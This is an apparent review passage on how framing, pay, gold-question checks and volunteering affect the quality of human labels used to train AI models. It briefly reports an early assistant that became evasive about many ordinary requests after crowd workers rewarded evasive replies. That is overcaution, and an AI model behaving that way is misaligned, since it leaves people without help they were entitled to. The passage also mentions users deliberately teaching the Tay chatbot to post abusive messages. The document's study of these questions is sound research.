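A stated purpose can influence what people mention when they describe an image in their own words. Newell and Ruths, in *How One Microtask Affects Another* (2016), asked Mechanical Turk workers to type five descriptive labels for each of ten images. They compared the effect of explaining the research with the effect of the images that workers had already labelled.

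Since no label was right or wrong, the researchers measured how much the answers changed instead of how good they were. They used the total variation distance, which is 0% when two groups give each answer equally often and 100% when the groups have no answers in common:

θ = ½ × the sum over all answers x of |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that a worker in the first or second group gives answer x. Workers can type thousands of different words, so estimating these probabilities directly would greatly exaggerate the distance. Newell and Ruths instead trained a program to guess a worker's group from the worker's labels. If the program guesses correctly a fraction η of the time, the distance is at least 2η − 1. This lower bound is zero when the program does no better than a coin toss (η = 50%) and rises to 50% when it is right 75% of the time.

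The first experiment had 476 workers. In one comparison, half the workers began with five pictures of food and half with five pictures of other cultural subjects, such as dance and sport. Everyone then labelled the same five pictures of meals from around the world. The earlier pictures shifted the labels by at least 51.3%. In the other comparison, workers saw the same pictures but read that either a nutrition foundation or a cultural foundation had funded the research. Which funder they read about made no significant difference (p = 0.29).

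That wasn't a fair comparison, because five pictures came between the funder's name and the test. In a second experiment with 1,666 workers, Newell and Ruths put the message naming the funder directly before the test pictures, which now showed food alongside other objects. Saying that the funder was a laboratory devoted to food, or one devoted to the other objects, changed the words workers used, but by too little to measure reliably.

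Another group of workers read that the study's purpose was to understand how people see either "Food and Ingredients" or "Objects and Tools", and had to pick that statement from a list before they could start. This shifted their labels by at least 36.1%. Changing the pictures workers saw earlier shifted labels by at least 30.6%, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.79). The stated purpose had a clear effect once workers had to pick it out, perhaps because they then took it as an instruction.

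Workers who had food in mind wrote "food" less often and "apple" and "cheese" more often. Whether this improves the labels depends on what the requester needs. A team building a recipe search would want the specific words, while a team sorting photos into broad categories might not.

The order of the items can also change annotators' answers, which complicates any test of how a stated purpose affects preference comparisons. An annotator who has just judged five answers about food poisoning may look harder for a safety error in the sixth. Newell and Ruths found that the first five pictures still affected labels on the fifth test picture, shifting them by 12.4%. To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers would need to show the same items in the same order to annotators who receive it and those who don't, or at least balance the order between the two groups.

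### People who believe they are training an AI

Annotators who know that a model will learn from their choices may also start making the choices they want it to learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money.

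Participants played 24 rounds online, always as the person responding to an offer. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and half supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Turning down $3 therefore cost a participant 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average.

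In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session with larger bonuses. A picture of a webcam reminded them in every round. Another 103 people heard nothing about training. Those told about the training rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did (p = 0.01), but accepted offers of $4 to $6 about as often.

Participants may have been training an opponent to pay them more later. The second experiment tested this by comparing 107 people who were told that only other participants would face the AI, 127 who expected to face it themselves, and 101 who were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the group told nothing (p < 0.001 for each), and they did not differ detectably from each other (p = 0.69). They also accepted fewer of the offers that the researchers classed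 as fair, mainly those of $4.

Treiman and colleagues plot the acceptance rates without giving the numbers, but their test statistics indicate roughly how large the shift was. The gap for unfair offers was roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.6 and 0.7 in the second. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision making*, a later paper from the same group, reports the same pattern across five experiments, whether or not participants could benefit from the training. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) says each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants. The researchers didn't ask people why they rejected offers. Some may have wanted to help strangers, and others may have hoped strangers were doing the same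 for them.

The effect may depend on whether people pay attention to the explanation. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some players could choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment found that long and short explanations had similar effects.

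Treiman and colleagues conclude that explaining AI training changes people's behaviour only if they engage with the explanation. But people chose whether to read it, and someone who cares about fairness may be more likely both to read such a notice and to reject a bad offer. The conclusion still fits the image-tagging experiment, in which a stated purpose had a clear effect only when workers had to repeat it. Requesters who mention the purpose once in a long instruction document may see no effect.

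### Different labels or better ones?

The ultimatum game has no correct answers, so a higher rejection rate doesn't by itself make the data better or worse. If a company wants to predict which offers people will accept in real negotiations, the choices of players who thought they were training an AI are misleading, because an AI trained on them would overestimate how often people refuse low offers. If the company wants its AI to make offers that people consider fair, those choices may be more useful, because the players gave up money to show what they would not accept.

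Annotators could change their choices in the same way when they compare a chat model's answers. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators think a long answer about storing rice is better than a short one because it includes a safety warning. If they all vote that way, the reward model would learn to score the long answer 1.4 points higher. But suppose 20 of those 80 vote for the short answer anyway, because they think chat models' answers are too long and want to discourage this. The long answer then gets only 60 votes, and its lead falls to 0.4 points. Those 20 annotators care about the model and have read both answers, but their votes no longer show which answer they think is better.

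Treiman told Washington University in St. Louis that her participants' wish to train an AI for fairness was encouraging, but that other people might have different agendas. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. A requester usually has more control than that over who supplies its labels, but telling annotators that they can influence a model will make some of them want to use that influence.

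Ordinary labelling may not show as large a shift as the ultimatum game did. In a Tetris study by Knox and colleagues, students gave similar feedback whether or not they knew an agent was learning from it. Those students were judging someone else's moves. In the ultimatum game, hearing about AI training gave people a new reason to reject offers they might otherwise have accepted for the money. Annotators are closer to the Tetris students, since they gain nothing directly from the answer they choose. The instructions still matter, because someone asked "Which reply would you rather get?" may choose differently from someone asked what a model should learn.

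### A worthy cause and a usable aim

A requester can tell annotators that their work supports a good cause, or explain how their labels will be used. Being told that the work helps medicine may keep people working, as it did in the cell experiment, but it doesn't help them choose between two flawed answers. Being told that the model will learn to copy whatever they reward can help with that choice, because they can then consider what would happen if the model gave the same kind of answer to everyone.

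Telling annotators what their labels were for might have helped with Anthropic's early assistant. Crowd workers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant then became evasive about many other requests too. A worker who knew that the model would repeat this behaviour elsewhere might have preferred a reply that refused the harmful part of a request but still offered help, if the task had allowed it.

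Annotators who know that a model learns to do what they reward can still label badly if they don't know what the requester wants from it. OpenAI's annotators in 2019 could have known that they were training a summariser to copy whole sentences and still not known that the researchers would object. But if a requester says that a model will help a robot avoid animals, annotators can infer that a wolf counts, even if the instructions only mention dogs.

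None of these experiments tests whether such an explanation helps people judge hard cases. In the cell and rangeland experiments, the researchers used clear cases and told people about a benefit of the work. Newell and Ruths changed what people noticed, but had no correct answers to compare their labels with. They cite a 2012 study by Kinnaird, Dabbish and Kiesler that comes closer. Workers in that study produced more and better responses after learning how their task fitted into a larger workflow, but this is different from being told how a model will learn from their choices.

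In 2023, Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. They point out that it could have been learning to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible for itself or to leave the participant with as little as possible. They expected people to respond differently to each goal and left the question for future research. In 2026, some participants chose to read about how their data would train an AI, but the researchers again measured how many unfair offers they rejected, which can't show whether their judgements had become more accurate.

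A direct test would randomly assign annotators to three groups with the same pay, instructions and items. The first would hear nothing about the purpose of the labels, the second would hear that the assistant helps families store food safely, and the third would hear that the assistant will imitate the answers they choose. Some items should make a shortcut fail, such as one with a polished answer that gives the wrong storage time. Others should have two flawed answers, with experts having already agreed which flaw is worse. If hearing about a good cause only makes people try harder, the second group should do better mainly on the items where a shortcut fails. If knowing how the model learns also helps people decide, the third group should do better than the second on the items with two flawed answers. The researchers would also need to report on everyone who left early, since a good cause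 may keep people who would otherwise have quit.

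## Do higher pay and checks on the work produce careful labels?

A requester can also pay annotators to be careful, and any benefit from this doesn't depend on whether they believe in the purpose of their labels. Experiments on crowd platforms suggest that higher pay leads workers to do more work but not better work, and that bonuses for quality help only on some tasks. One of these experiments asked workers factual questions about a website, and none used preference comparisons. Researchers have studied preference comparisons in two mathematical models of how annotators respond to bonuses and in one small experiment with paid annotators.

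### More pay for the same work

Mason and Watts (2009) varied workers' pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Better-paid workers did more work, but the quality was no higher. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against one seen earlier. Workers who were paid more thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. According to the Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, Watts presented the data as a challenge to the idea that high pay ensures good work, which is often used to argue for bankers' bonuses and teachers' salaries.

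A higher rate per item pays the same for careless and careful labels. It gives people a reason to label more items but not to spend longer on each, so the finding doesn't rule out that bonuses for quality could help. Mason and Watts also found that workers paid for completing a set amount (a quota) did better work for less money than workers paid for each unit (an equivalent piece rate).

### Fourteen incentive schemes

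Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (full article in Horton's *Research Papers*), compared 14 schemes for motivating workers. They randomly assigned 2,159 Mechanical Turk workers to these schemes and two comparison groups. Workers in the schemes and the main comparison group answered five questions about a website, on topics such as its avatars and sources of revenue.

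Six schemes used only social or psychological pressure. In one, a researcher thanked workers and introduced himself with his first name and photo. In another, workers read that it was important to do their job well. Seven schemes involved money or the promise of future work, and one put workers in teams that competed for a bonus.

Random guessing would have produced about 1.6 correct answers out of five. According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the comparison group averaged 2.08, and only the two best schemes did significantly better, each adding almost half an answer.

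In one of them, workers read that the researchers would review at least one answer, and that workers would lose 10% of their potential bonus each time they disagreed with the majority. In the other, called Bayesian Truth Serum, workers gave their own answers and predicted other people's. They had a better chance of winning a bonus if their answers turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if the group predicts that 20% of people will choose an answer and 30% do, that answer scores well even though most people did not choose it.

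According to a Harvard summary of *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. That dependence can't be the whole explanation, because a 10% reward for agreeing with the majority also depended on peers' answers and made no significant difference. A 10% reward for accuracy made no significant difference either. Perhaps workers responded more to the prospect of losing money than of gaining it.

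The experiment also couldn't detect small improvements. Shaw and colleagues used a strict standard of significance because they were testing so many schemes. To meet it, a typical group would have had to beat the comparison group by an average of more than a third of a correct answer per worker, out of five, assuming each worker's answers were independent. Some of the other 12 schemes may therefore have helped a little. Even under the two best schemes, workers got about half the answers wrong.

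### When effort can change the answer

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk that bonuses for good work improved its quality on some tasks. On those tasks, it made little difference how good the work had to be to earn the bonus.

A bonus can improve a label only if more effort would improve it. Ho and Yin's workers spent longer on dog photos when they expected to discuss them, but did no better. The same expectation did improve their audio transcripts. In the website experiment, workers got 47.6% of answers about revenue right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People who score below chance have probably misunderstood something, and a bonus wouldn't correct the misunderstanding.

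Annotators must also believe that someone will notice whether they are careful. Chandler and Kapelner's workers marked cells less accurately after reading that the requester would discard their clicks, although their pay stayed the same. Shaw and colleagues told one group of workers that its answers would be reviewed for accuracy, and found no significant improvement. Many workers may already assume that a requester will check their work and might refuse to pay. If so, they learn little from being told about a review, but they lose a reason to be careful when they read that their work will be discarded.

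By this reasoning, a bonus could help with the question about storing rice, because an annotator who takes the time to look up the answer can find the error. It would help less when an annotator is choosing between two correct answers in different styles, because extra time may not change which one they prefer.

### The annotator's side of the bargain

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which share four authors, both model bonuses for preference annotators. They describe two problems that a company labelling photographs doesn't usually have. A preference comparison often has no true answer, because careful people can prefer different outputs. A company also can't judge its preference annotators by the finished model, because it trains the model on many people's labels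 mixed together, often with AI-generated data, and tests it on dozens of measures.

Both papers treat labelling as what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, here the requester, pays an agent, the annotator, for effort that the principal can't see. *How Humans Help LLMs* describes the situation with four elements:

- Effort, written η, is the share of comparisons that the annotator judges carefully. The annotator picks at random on the rest.
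- Cost is the time and trouble of being careful, which rises with η.
- The signal is the result of checking n of the annotator's labels.
- The contract is the rule that turns the signal into pay, such as a base payment plus a bonus for passing enough checks.

The requester announces the contract, and the annotator then chooses the η that gives the best balance between the value of the expected pay and the cost of care. Each checked label passes with probability

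P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how well the check separates care from guessing. Random clicking passes half the time whatever c is. If c is 0.9, a fully careful annotator passes 95% of checks, and if c is 0, care makes no difference.

The obvious check is to have an expert label the same pair. In that case c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers output A and q is the chance that the expert does. If both chances are 90%, c is 0.64 and a careful annotator agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If both are 60%, c is 0.04 and they agree 52% of the time. On pairs this close, an expert would have to check about 6,800 labels to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who clicks at random, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

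Real datasets contain many close pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* uses four preference datasets to calculate, on optimistic assumptions, how many labels an expert would need to check to reduce the risk of misjudging an annotator to a reasonable level. For three of the datasets, the number is between 100 and 500. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to redo a few hundred of them. The researchers note that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

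Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they choose the same output both times. This test needs no expert, and annotators with unusual tastes can pass it. In the paper's calculations, it usually beats expert checks, especially on datasets where preferences are evenly divided. The main calculation assumes that careful annotators contradict themselves only 1% of the time, but the researchers report the same overall pattern with other rates. They didn't test the scheme with paid annotators. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students contradicted their own scores far more often, which suggests that 1% is optimistic, although that study compared two ways of asking and didn't repeat the same question.

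### A bonus that does or doesn't cover the cost of care

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, and judging a pair carefully takes a minute longer than clicking at random. At $12 an hour, that minute is worth 20 cents, so judging every pair carefully takes $200 worth of extra time a week. The requester mixes in ten gold questions and pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least nine right. A careful annotator gets each gold question right 95% of the time.

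A careful annotator then has a 91.4% chance of earning the bonus, and a random clicker has a 1.1% chance. Being careful raises the chance by about 90 percentage points, so it pays only if 90% of the bonus is more than $200, which requires a bonus above about $221. The table shows the results for bonuses above and below that amount, along with two strategies that get around the checks.

| What the annotator does | Chance of the bonus | Cost of care | Expected gain from a $200 bonus | Expected gain from a $250 bonus |
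|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair carefully | 91% | $200 | −$17 | $28 |
| Clicks at random | 1% | $0 | $2 | $3 |
| Recognises the gold questions and is careful only on those | 91% | $2 | $181 | $226 |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is the accepted one on nine of the ten | 100% | $0 | $200 | $250 |

An annotator who considers only money and time will click at random for a $200 bonus, but a $250 bonus makes careful work the better choice. With only one gold question, a random clicker would have a 50% chance of passing, and the requester would have to offer more than $444 to make careful work worthwhile.

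Annotators can also take care on only some of the pairs. If the requester keeps the $250 bonus but lowers the pass mark from nine to seven, the annotator gains the most on average by taking care on about two-thirds of them. This costs the annotator $133 and earns the bonus 88% of the time, for an expected gain of $86. Taking care on every pair almost guarantees the bonus but leaves a gain of only $50.

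### How much more checking helps

To solve this problem with more gold questions, the requester also has to raise the pass mark. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 70, the annotator in the example would be careful only about 60% of the time, because scores on a larger test are more predictable and people can aim closer to the pass mark. The golden-questions paper makes the general point that if the pass mark stays fixed, annotators' effort moves towards the minimum needed to pass as the number of checks grows.

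Both papers calculate how much the requester loses by relying on checks instead of seeing effort directly. Checks involve luck, so even a careful annotator sometimes misses the bonus. People generally dislike that kind of risk, and the requester has to pay them extra to accept it. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(n log n) for an all-or-nothing bonus
- 1 / n for pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed

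Increasing the number of checks from 25 to 100 therefore cuts the loss to about 42% of its earlier size with a bonus, and to 25% with steadily rising pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can shrink the loss faster than 1/n. These results describe how quickly the loss shrinks once n is large, not its dollar amount at any particular n.

Earlier theoretical results were more favorable to bonuses. They showed that the loss falls exponentially if annotators can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort, since those levels can be told apart with a modest number of checks. It is much harder to detect annotators who can cut their effort a little at a time.

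Steadily rising pay also has a drawback, according to the golden-questions paper, because it gives the requester less control over how careful annotators choose to be than a pass mark, which sets a clear standard. With steadily rising pay, the number of checks wouldn't matter if annotators didn't mind risk at all. In the example, the requester could pay $444 multiplied by the share of gold questions answered correctly. A random clicker would expect $222 and a careful annotator $422, and the $200 difference exactly matches the cost of being careful. The requester could lower the base pay to recover the money that random clickers collect, if the law and the market allowed it.

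### Choosing gold questions for preference data

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their model. Each question should have a certain answer, so that a wrong response indicates carelessness rather than a difference of taste. It should also look like the ordinary items, so that annotators treat both the same way. They recommend using a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can cheat more easily on a small set.

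They suggest finding these questions with an existing reward model. The requester uses the model to predict the preference for each pair and keeps the pairs with predictions furthest from 50%. Experts can then remove any doubtful ones. The researchers tested this on six datasets. In most of them, a reward model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded labels for the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions.

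This method may reproduce the reward model's faults in the gold questions. A model trained on labels from annotators who favoured long answers will have the highest confidence when one answer is long and polished and the other is short and plain. Gold questions chosen from those pairs would reward annotators for using length as a shortcut. High agreement with the recorded labels doesn't rule this out, because the people who produced those labels may have had the same bias. GPT-4 produced the labels in one of the six datasets.

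The researchers also recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, to choose the safer of two chat-model replies. Each person judged nine pairs, including two gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both gold questions right. The gold questions looked like any other item for half the participants, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to choose a particular reply.

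| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which reply to choose | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. The two gaps differ by about four points, or less than a third of one question per person, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference. The comparison is also flawed because, in the published version, one check conflicts with the general instructions to choose the safer reply. Its prompt is a request for ways to use social media to hurt a former partner, and annotators are told to choose the reply that explains how. Someone who carefully followed the general instructions would have failed this check,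 which could have narrowed the gap.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a bonus makes people more careful, because it had no comparison group doing the same work for fixed pay. The researchers suggest that realistic gold questions may encourage careful behaviour, but their results would look the same if these questions only identified people who were already careful or good at judging safety. They cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris, who found that rewards based on gold questions made crowd workers more accurate, but that study used human-resources tasks.

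### Annotators who recognise the checks

The model depends on annotators treating checked and unchecked items alike. In the worked example, someone who can recognise the ten gold questions spends $2 worth of care on them and expects to gain $226, about eight times as much as someone who is careful throughout. A larger bonus gives annotators more reason to learn which questions are gold, or to share that information with other workers. OpenAI had a related problem in 2019, when its gold questions became easier to recognise as its language model's summaries changed.

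Requesters sometimes make gold questions visible on purpose to teach annotators, but they need fresh ones for any later test that decides pay.

The model also assumes that a careless annotator picks at random. In the worked example, someone who always chooses the longer answer passes every time with no effort, while a careful annotator sometimes fails. No bonus can make care the better choice, and a requester who raises the bonus only pays more for the shortcut. Showing pairs twice doesn't help either, because a fixed rule gives the same label both times. The remedy is still a gold set with items like the rice question, where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

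### Honest annotators who fail

A bonus can also penalize people for disagreeing with the majority. Suppose two of the ten gold questions are matters of taste, and a careful annotator prefers the other answer on both. That person will almost never reach the pass mark of nine. The $250 then rewards guessing the requester's opinion, and annotators who learn this may stop reporting their own. Excluding questions of taste from the gold set avoids the problem, but then the bonus rewards care only on clear cases.

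Paying for agreement with other annotators raises the same difficulty. In the website experiment, the threatened penalty for disagreeing with the majority improved accuracy, but the questions had correct answers and the majority was often right. On a preference comparison, the same rule would pay a minority to hide its view. Bayesian Truth Serum, which was designed to draw out honest opinions, might work better because an uncommon answer can still score well if it is more common than people expected. But Shaw and colleagues used it for factual questions and didn't apply its usual method of weighting the answers, so their result doesn't show that it would improve preference data.

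A milder option is to let annotators skip questions. Liu and colleagues cite a payment system by Shah and Zhou that uses gold questions to encourage workers to answer only when confident. This would reduce guessing but leave the requester with fewer labels on the close pairs.

### What the models leave out

In both papers, annotators weigh only pay against effort. If that were so, someone who received a fixed payment and whose work was not checked would have no reason to be careful. Yet workers in the main comparison group of the website experiment, who could not earn a bonus, averaged 2.08 correct answers, compared with about 1.6 for guessing. They may have feared that the requester would reject poor work, in which case avoiding rejection would have motivated them as a bonus does. They may also have wanted to do the job properly, or found it easier to answer honestly than to pretend.

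If annotators put in some effort anyway, a requester may need a smaller bonus than the model predicts. In the worked example, the requester has to pay for all $200 of care, but if an annotator would be careful on half the pairs without a bonus, the requester only has to pay for care on the other half.

Annotators may also have aims of their own. *How Humans Help LLMs* mentions a different model, by Hao and Duan, in which annotators misreport their preferences to shift the trained system towards their own interests. Players in Treiman and colleagues' experiments similarly gave up money by rejecting unfair offers, although their aims may have been fairer. An annotator with such aims can answer every gold question correctly, earn the bonus, and still vote strategically on the pairs that have no accepted answer. The models also assume that a bonus doesn't change an annotator's own interest in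 the task.

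## Do volunteers and people who enjoy the task give better labels?

A bonus could weaken an annotator's own interest in the work, and some researchers think this already happens on paid labelling platforms. There is little direct evidence that interested annotators label better. In one comparison, volunteers searching for planets were about as accurate as suitably paid workers. In an experiment with car advertisements, workers found one order of labelling more varied than another but were no more accurate when they used it. Neither study used preference comparisons. Volunteers wrote and ranked chat replies for the OpenAssistant project and wrote examples in 65 languages for the Aya project, but neither project compared them with paid annotators.

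### The argument that pay drives out interest

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that the usual way of buying labels lowers their quality. Platforms built for speed and scale split work into small, repetitive tasks and pay for each one. Workers come to see money as their reason for doing the tasks and lose sight of the work's purpose. As quality falls, requesters add bonuses and checks, which leave workers with even less freedom. Workers then take shortcuts, such as pasting in a chat model's answer, which requesters often miss because careless work can look much like careful work.

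The main experiment they cite, from 1973, studied preschool children who already enjoyed drawing, and didn't involve labelling. Children who expected and received a reward for drawing spent less time drawing by choice afterwards than children who got no reward or a surprise one. The drawings by children who expected a reward were also slightly worse.

That experiment mainly shows what can happen to people's existing interest in a task once rewards stop. But requesters usually keep paying annotators while they label, and many annotators may have started with little interest in the task. Bonuses for good work have also improved quality on some crowd tasks.

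Santy and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce a great deal of useful text. But those sites differ from labelling platforms in their tasks and users as well as in pay. Santy and colleagues also base their definition of quality on "naturalness", meaning that people behave as they would in everyday life, which favours unpaid activity. Comparing two chat-model answers is an artificial task whoever does it, and a requester can't use naturalness to judge whether the annotator noticed the wrong storage time for rice.

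### Changing the order of a dull task

In *Paintings, Not Noise*, Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) tested whether the order of items could make labelling more motivating. They drew on self-determination theory, which holds that intrinsic motivation depends on feeling free to choose, capable and connected to others. They expected more varied work to make labellers feel freer, and so to improve their motivation and performance.

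The researchers analysed data from 176 Mechanical Turk workers, who each earned $9.15 for a session of about an hour. Every worker decided whether each of the same 44 car advertisements showed human relationships, social status, joy, or freedom and mobility. One group checked all the advertisements for one theme before starting the next theme. Another answered all four questions about one advertisement before moving on to the next. The third group got the questions in random order.

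| Order of the questions | Felt variety | Felt freedom | Intrinsic motivation | Correct labels per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theme at a time | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| One advertisement at a time | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 14.4 |
| Random | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 12.5 |

The first three measures come from a questionnaire and run from 0 to 1. Random order mixes the questions most thoroughly, but workers found it significantly less varied than doing one theme at a time (p = 0.031). Knaeble and colleagues suggest that workers lose the sense of variety when questions change constantly at random, but notice a switch to a new theme after a long stretch on another.

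Workers who found the task more varied tended to report more freedom, more intrinsic motivation and less boredom. The researchers found no such link from variety to performance (p = 0.618). Accuracy was within about one percentage point of 85% in every group, so the differences in the last column come from speed. Workers who did one advertisement at a time produced 15% more correct labels per minute than those given a random order, perhaps because they didn't have to take in a new picture for each question.

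This is a weak test of whether motivation improves labels, because the order of the questions barely changed motivation. The largest gap, 0.70 against 0.63, wasn't significant (p = 0.097). The researchers also think one session may be too short for motivation to affect performance. An annotator who compares chat-model answers for months has much more time to get bored.

Grouping preference comparisons by topic might save time, but it could also bias the labels. In Newell and Ruths's image-tagging experiments, earlier items influenced later labels.

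### Volunteers and paid workers looking for planets

*Volunteering Versus Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared volunteers with paid workers on the same data. The volunteers came from Planet Hunters, a Zooniverse project that looks for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star blocks a little of the light, which leaves a dip in a graph of the star's brightness. Volunteers had already marked the dips they saw, and the researchers gave the same graphs to Mechanical Turk workers.

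The researchers could check the answers because 250 of the 1,000 graphs contained simulated dips. They measured how hard each one was to see:

difficulty = typical random change between neighbouring points / depth of the dip

For example, a planet the size of Jupiter would dim our sun by about 1%. If the random changes in brightness are about 0.2%, the difficulty is 0.2 and the dip is fairly easy to spot, but if they are about 1%, the difficulty is 1 and the dip can be hard to tell from the random changes.

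In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 356 paid workers to three pay schemes, none of which depended on accuracy. They set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar.

| | Volunteers | Paid per mark | Paid per graph | Paid per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | None | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 50 | 28 | 21 | 35 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 65.6% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 71.3% |
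| Share of simulated dips found | 51.8% | 48.5% | 45.4% | 49.7% |

Volunteers found slightly more of the dips than any paid group, but a larger share of the marks from workers paid per minute were correct. Mao and colleagues conclude that paid workers can match volunteers if the requester pays them in the right way. The volunteers' longer times may include time spent on questions that the paid workers didn't have to answer.

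Volunteers did better relative to paid workers on harder graphs. On the easiest graphs, volunteers' marks were correct less often than those of workers paid per graph or per minute. On the hardest graphs, volunteers' marks were correct significantly more often than those of workers paid per graph or per mark. This is encouraging for requesters who hope that interest in the task improves labels, since shortcuts do the most damage on hard items.

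But the volunteers may have known more. Some were keen amateur astronomers who discussed the data in a forum and wrote their own analysis software, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The two groups also used different screens. And the researchers had used the original Planet Hunters results to remove especially confusing graphs, which may have made the volunteers look more accurate.

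Paid workers cared about quality too. When the researchers asked them why they had stopped, many said they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some feared that a rejection would keep them from getting future jobs, but others didn't want to give the requester bad data.

### OpenAssistant

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open dataset for training chat assistants, built by more than 13,500 volunteers. It contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, about 95% of them submitted by people, and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages, and others then rated the messages and ranked the replies. The project therefore collected a kind of preference data, but on replies written by people instead of a model.

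Volunteers earned points, rose through levels and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A reply could earn many more points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if they marked it as spam. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" that listed users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received, which helped a few moderators decide whose work to check.

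Some of the incentives conflicted with the instructions. The guidelines told volunteers to keep replies concise and not to rank them by length, but a progress bar under the reply box encouraged longer messages. Some volunteers also pasted in text from ChatGPT, although the guidelines forbade it. The team banned those it caught and searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model", but couldn't remove every case. These volunteers took this shortcut without being paid, perhaps to earn points, although Santy and colleagues blame such shortcuts on systems that rely on pay.

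In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 96% were glad to have taken part, but only 62% found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. The paid annotators who answered OpenAI's InstructGPT survey were more positive, but both surveys were voluntary, so we can't tell from them which group enjoyed the work more. The OpenAssistant answers suggest that people may volunteer because they support a project, even if they don't much like the task.

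It is hard to judge from the finished models how careful the volunteers were. One model trained with RLHF got a higher chat rating than a similar model trained only on examples (1,068 against 979) but a lower coding score (0.15 against 0.20). Kilcher and colleagues didn't see the consistent gains that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. They suggest this is partly because their volunteers ranked human-written replies, whereas OpenAI's annotators ranked the model's own outputs.

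### Aya

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which volunteers wrote prompts and answers in languages they spoke fluently. The project had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, and the final dataset contains 204,114 prompt-answer pairs. The volunteers also edited and rated each other's work, but they didn't make preference comparisons.

Volunteers earned two points for a new pair and up to three for rating and editing an existing one. Leaderboards, which users could filter by language, showed daily, weekly and total points. Halfway through, the researchers added a quality measure called the Aya Score, based on the average rating other volunteers gave a person's work.

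Volunteers then contributed more and wrote longer answers. This isn't clear evidence of better quality, because the project had no comparison group and one guideline specifically asked people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Reviewers also approved of longer texts slightly more often (a correlation of 0.27), so volunteers might have raised their scores by padding their answers.

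Most volunteers didn't stay long, and the average one was active on five days. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every example. One person did all the writing and editing in Zulu, and another did all of it in Sindhi, so either person's mistakes or habits could run through all the data in their language.

One contributor submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding the format. Each entry gave an extract from a text and its continuation, but no instruction to continue the text. This person was clearly willing to work, and feedback after the first few entries could have prevented most of the errors. Singh and colleagues cite the case to show why they needed a systematic way to review submissions.

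### Who volunteers, and for what

Both projects have ended, and newer models have long since surpassed those trained on their data. The volunteers' handwritten examples were only part of the training material. *Aya Model* (2024) lists another 18.9 million examples made by fitting existing data into templates, about 93 times as many as the handwritten ones. People still label for free, for example on Arena or by clicking the feedback buttons in chat products.

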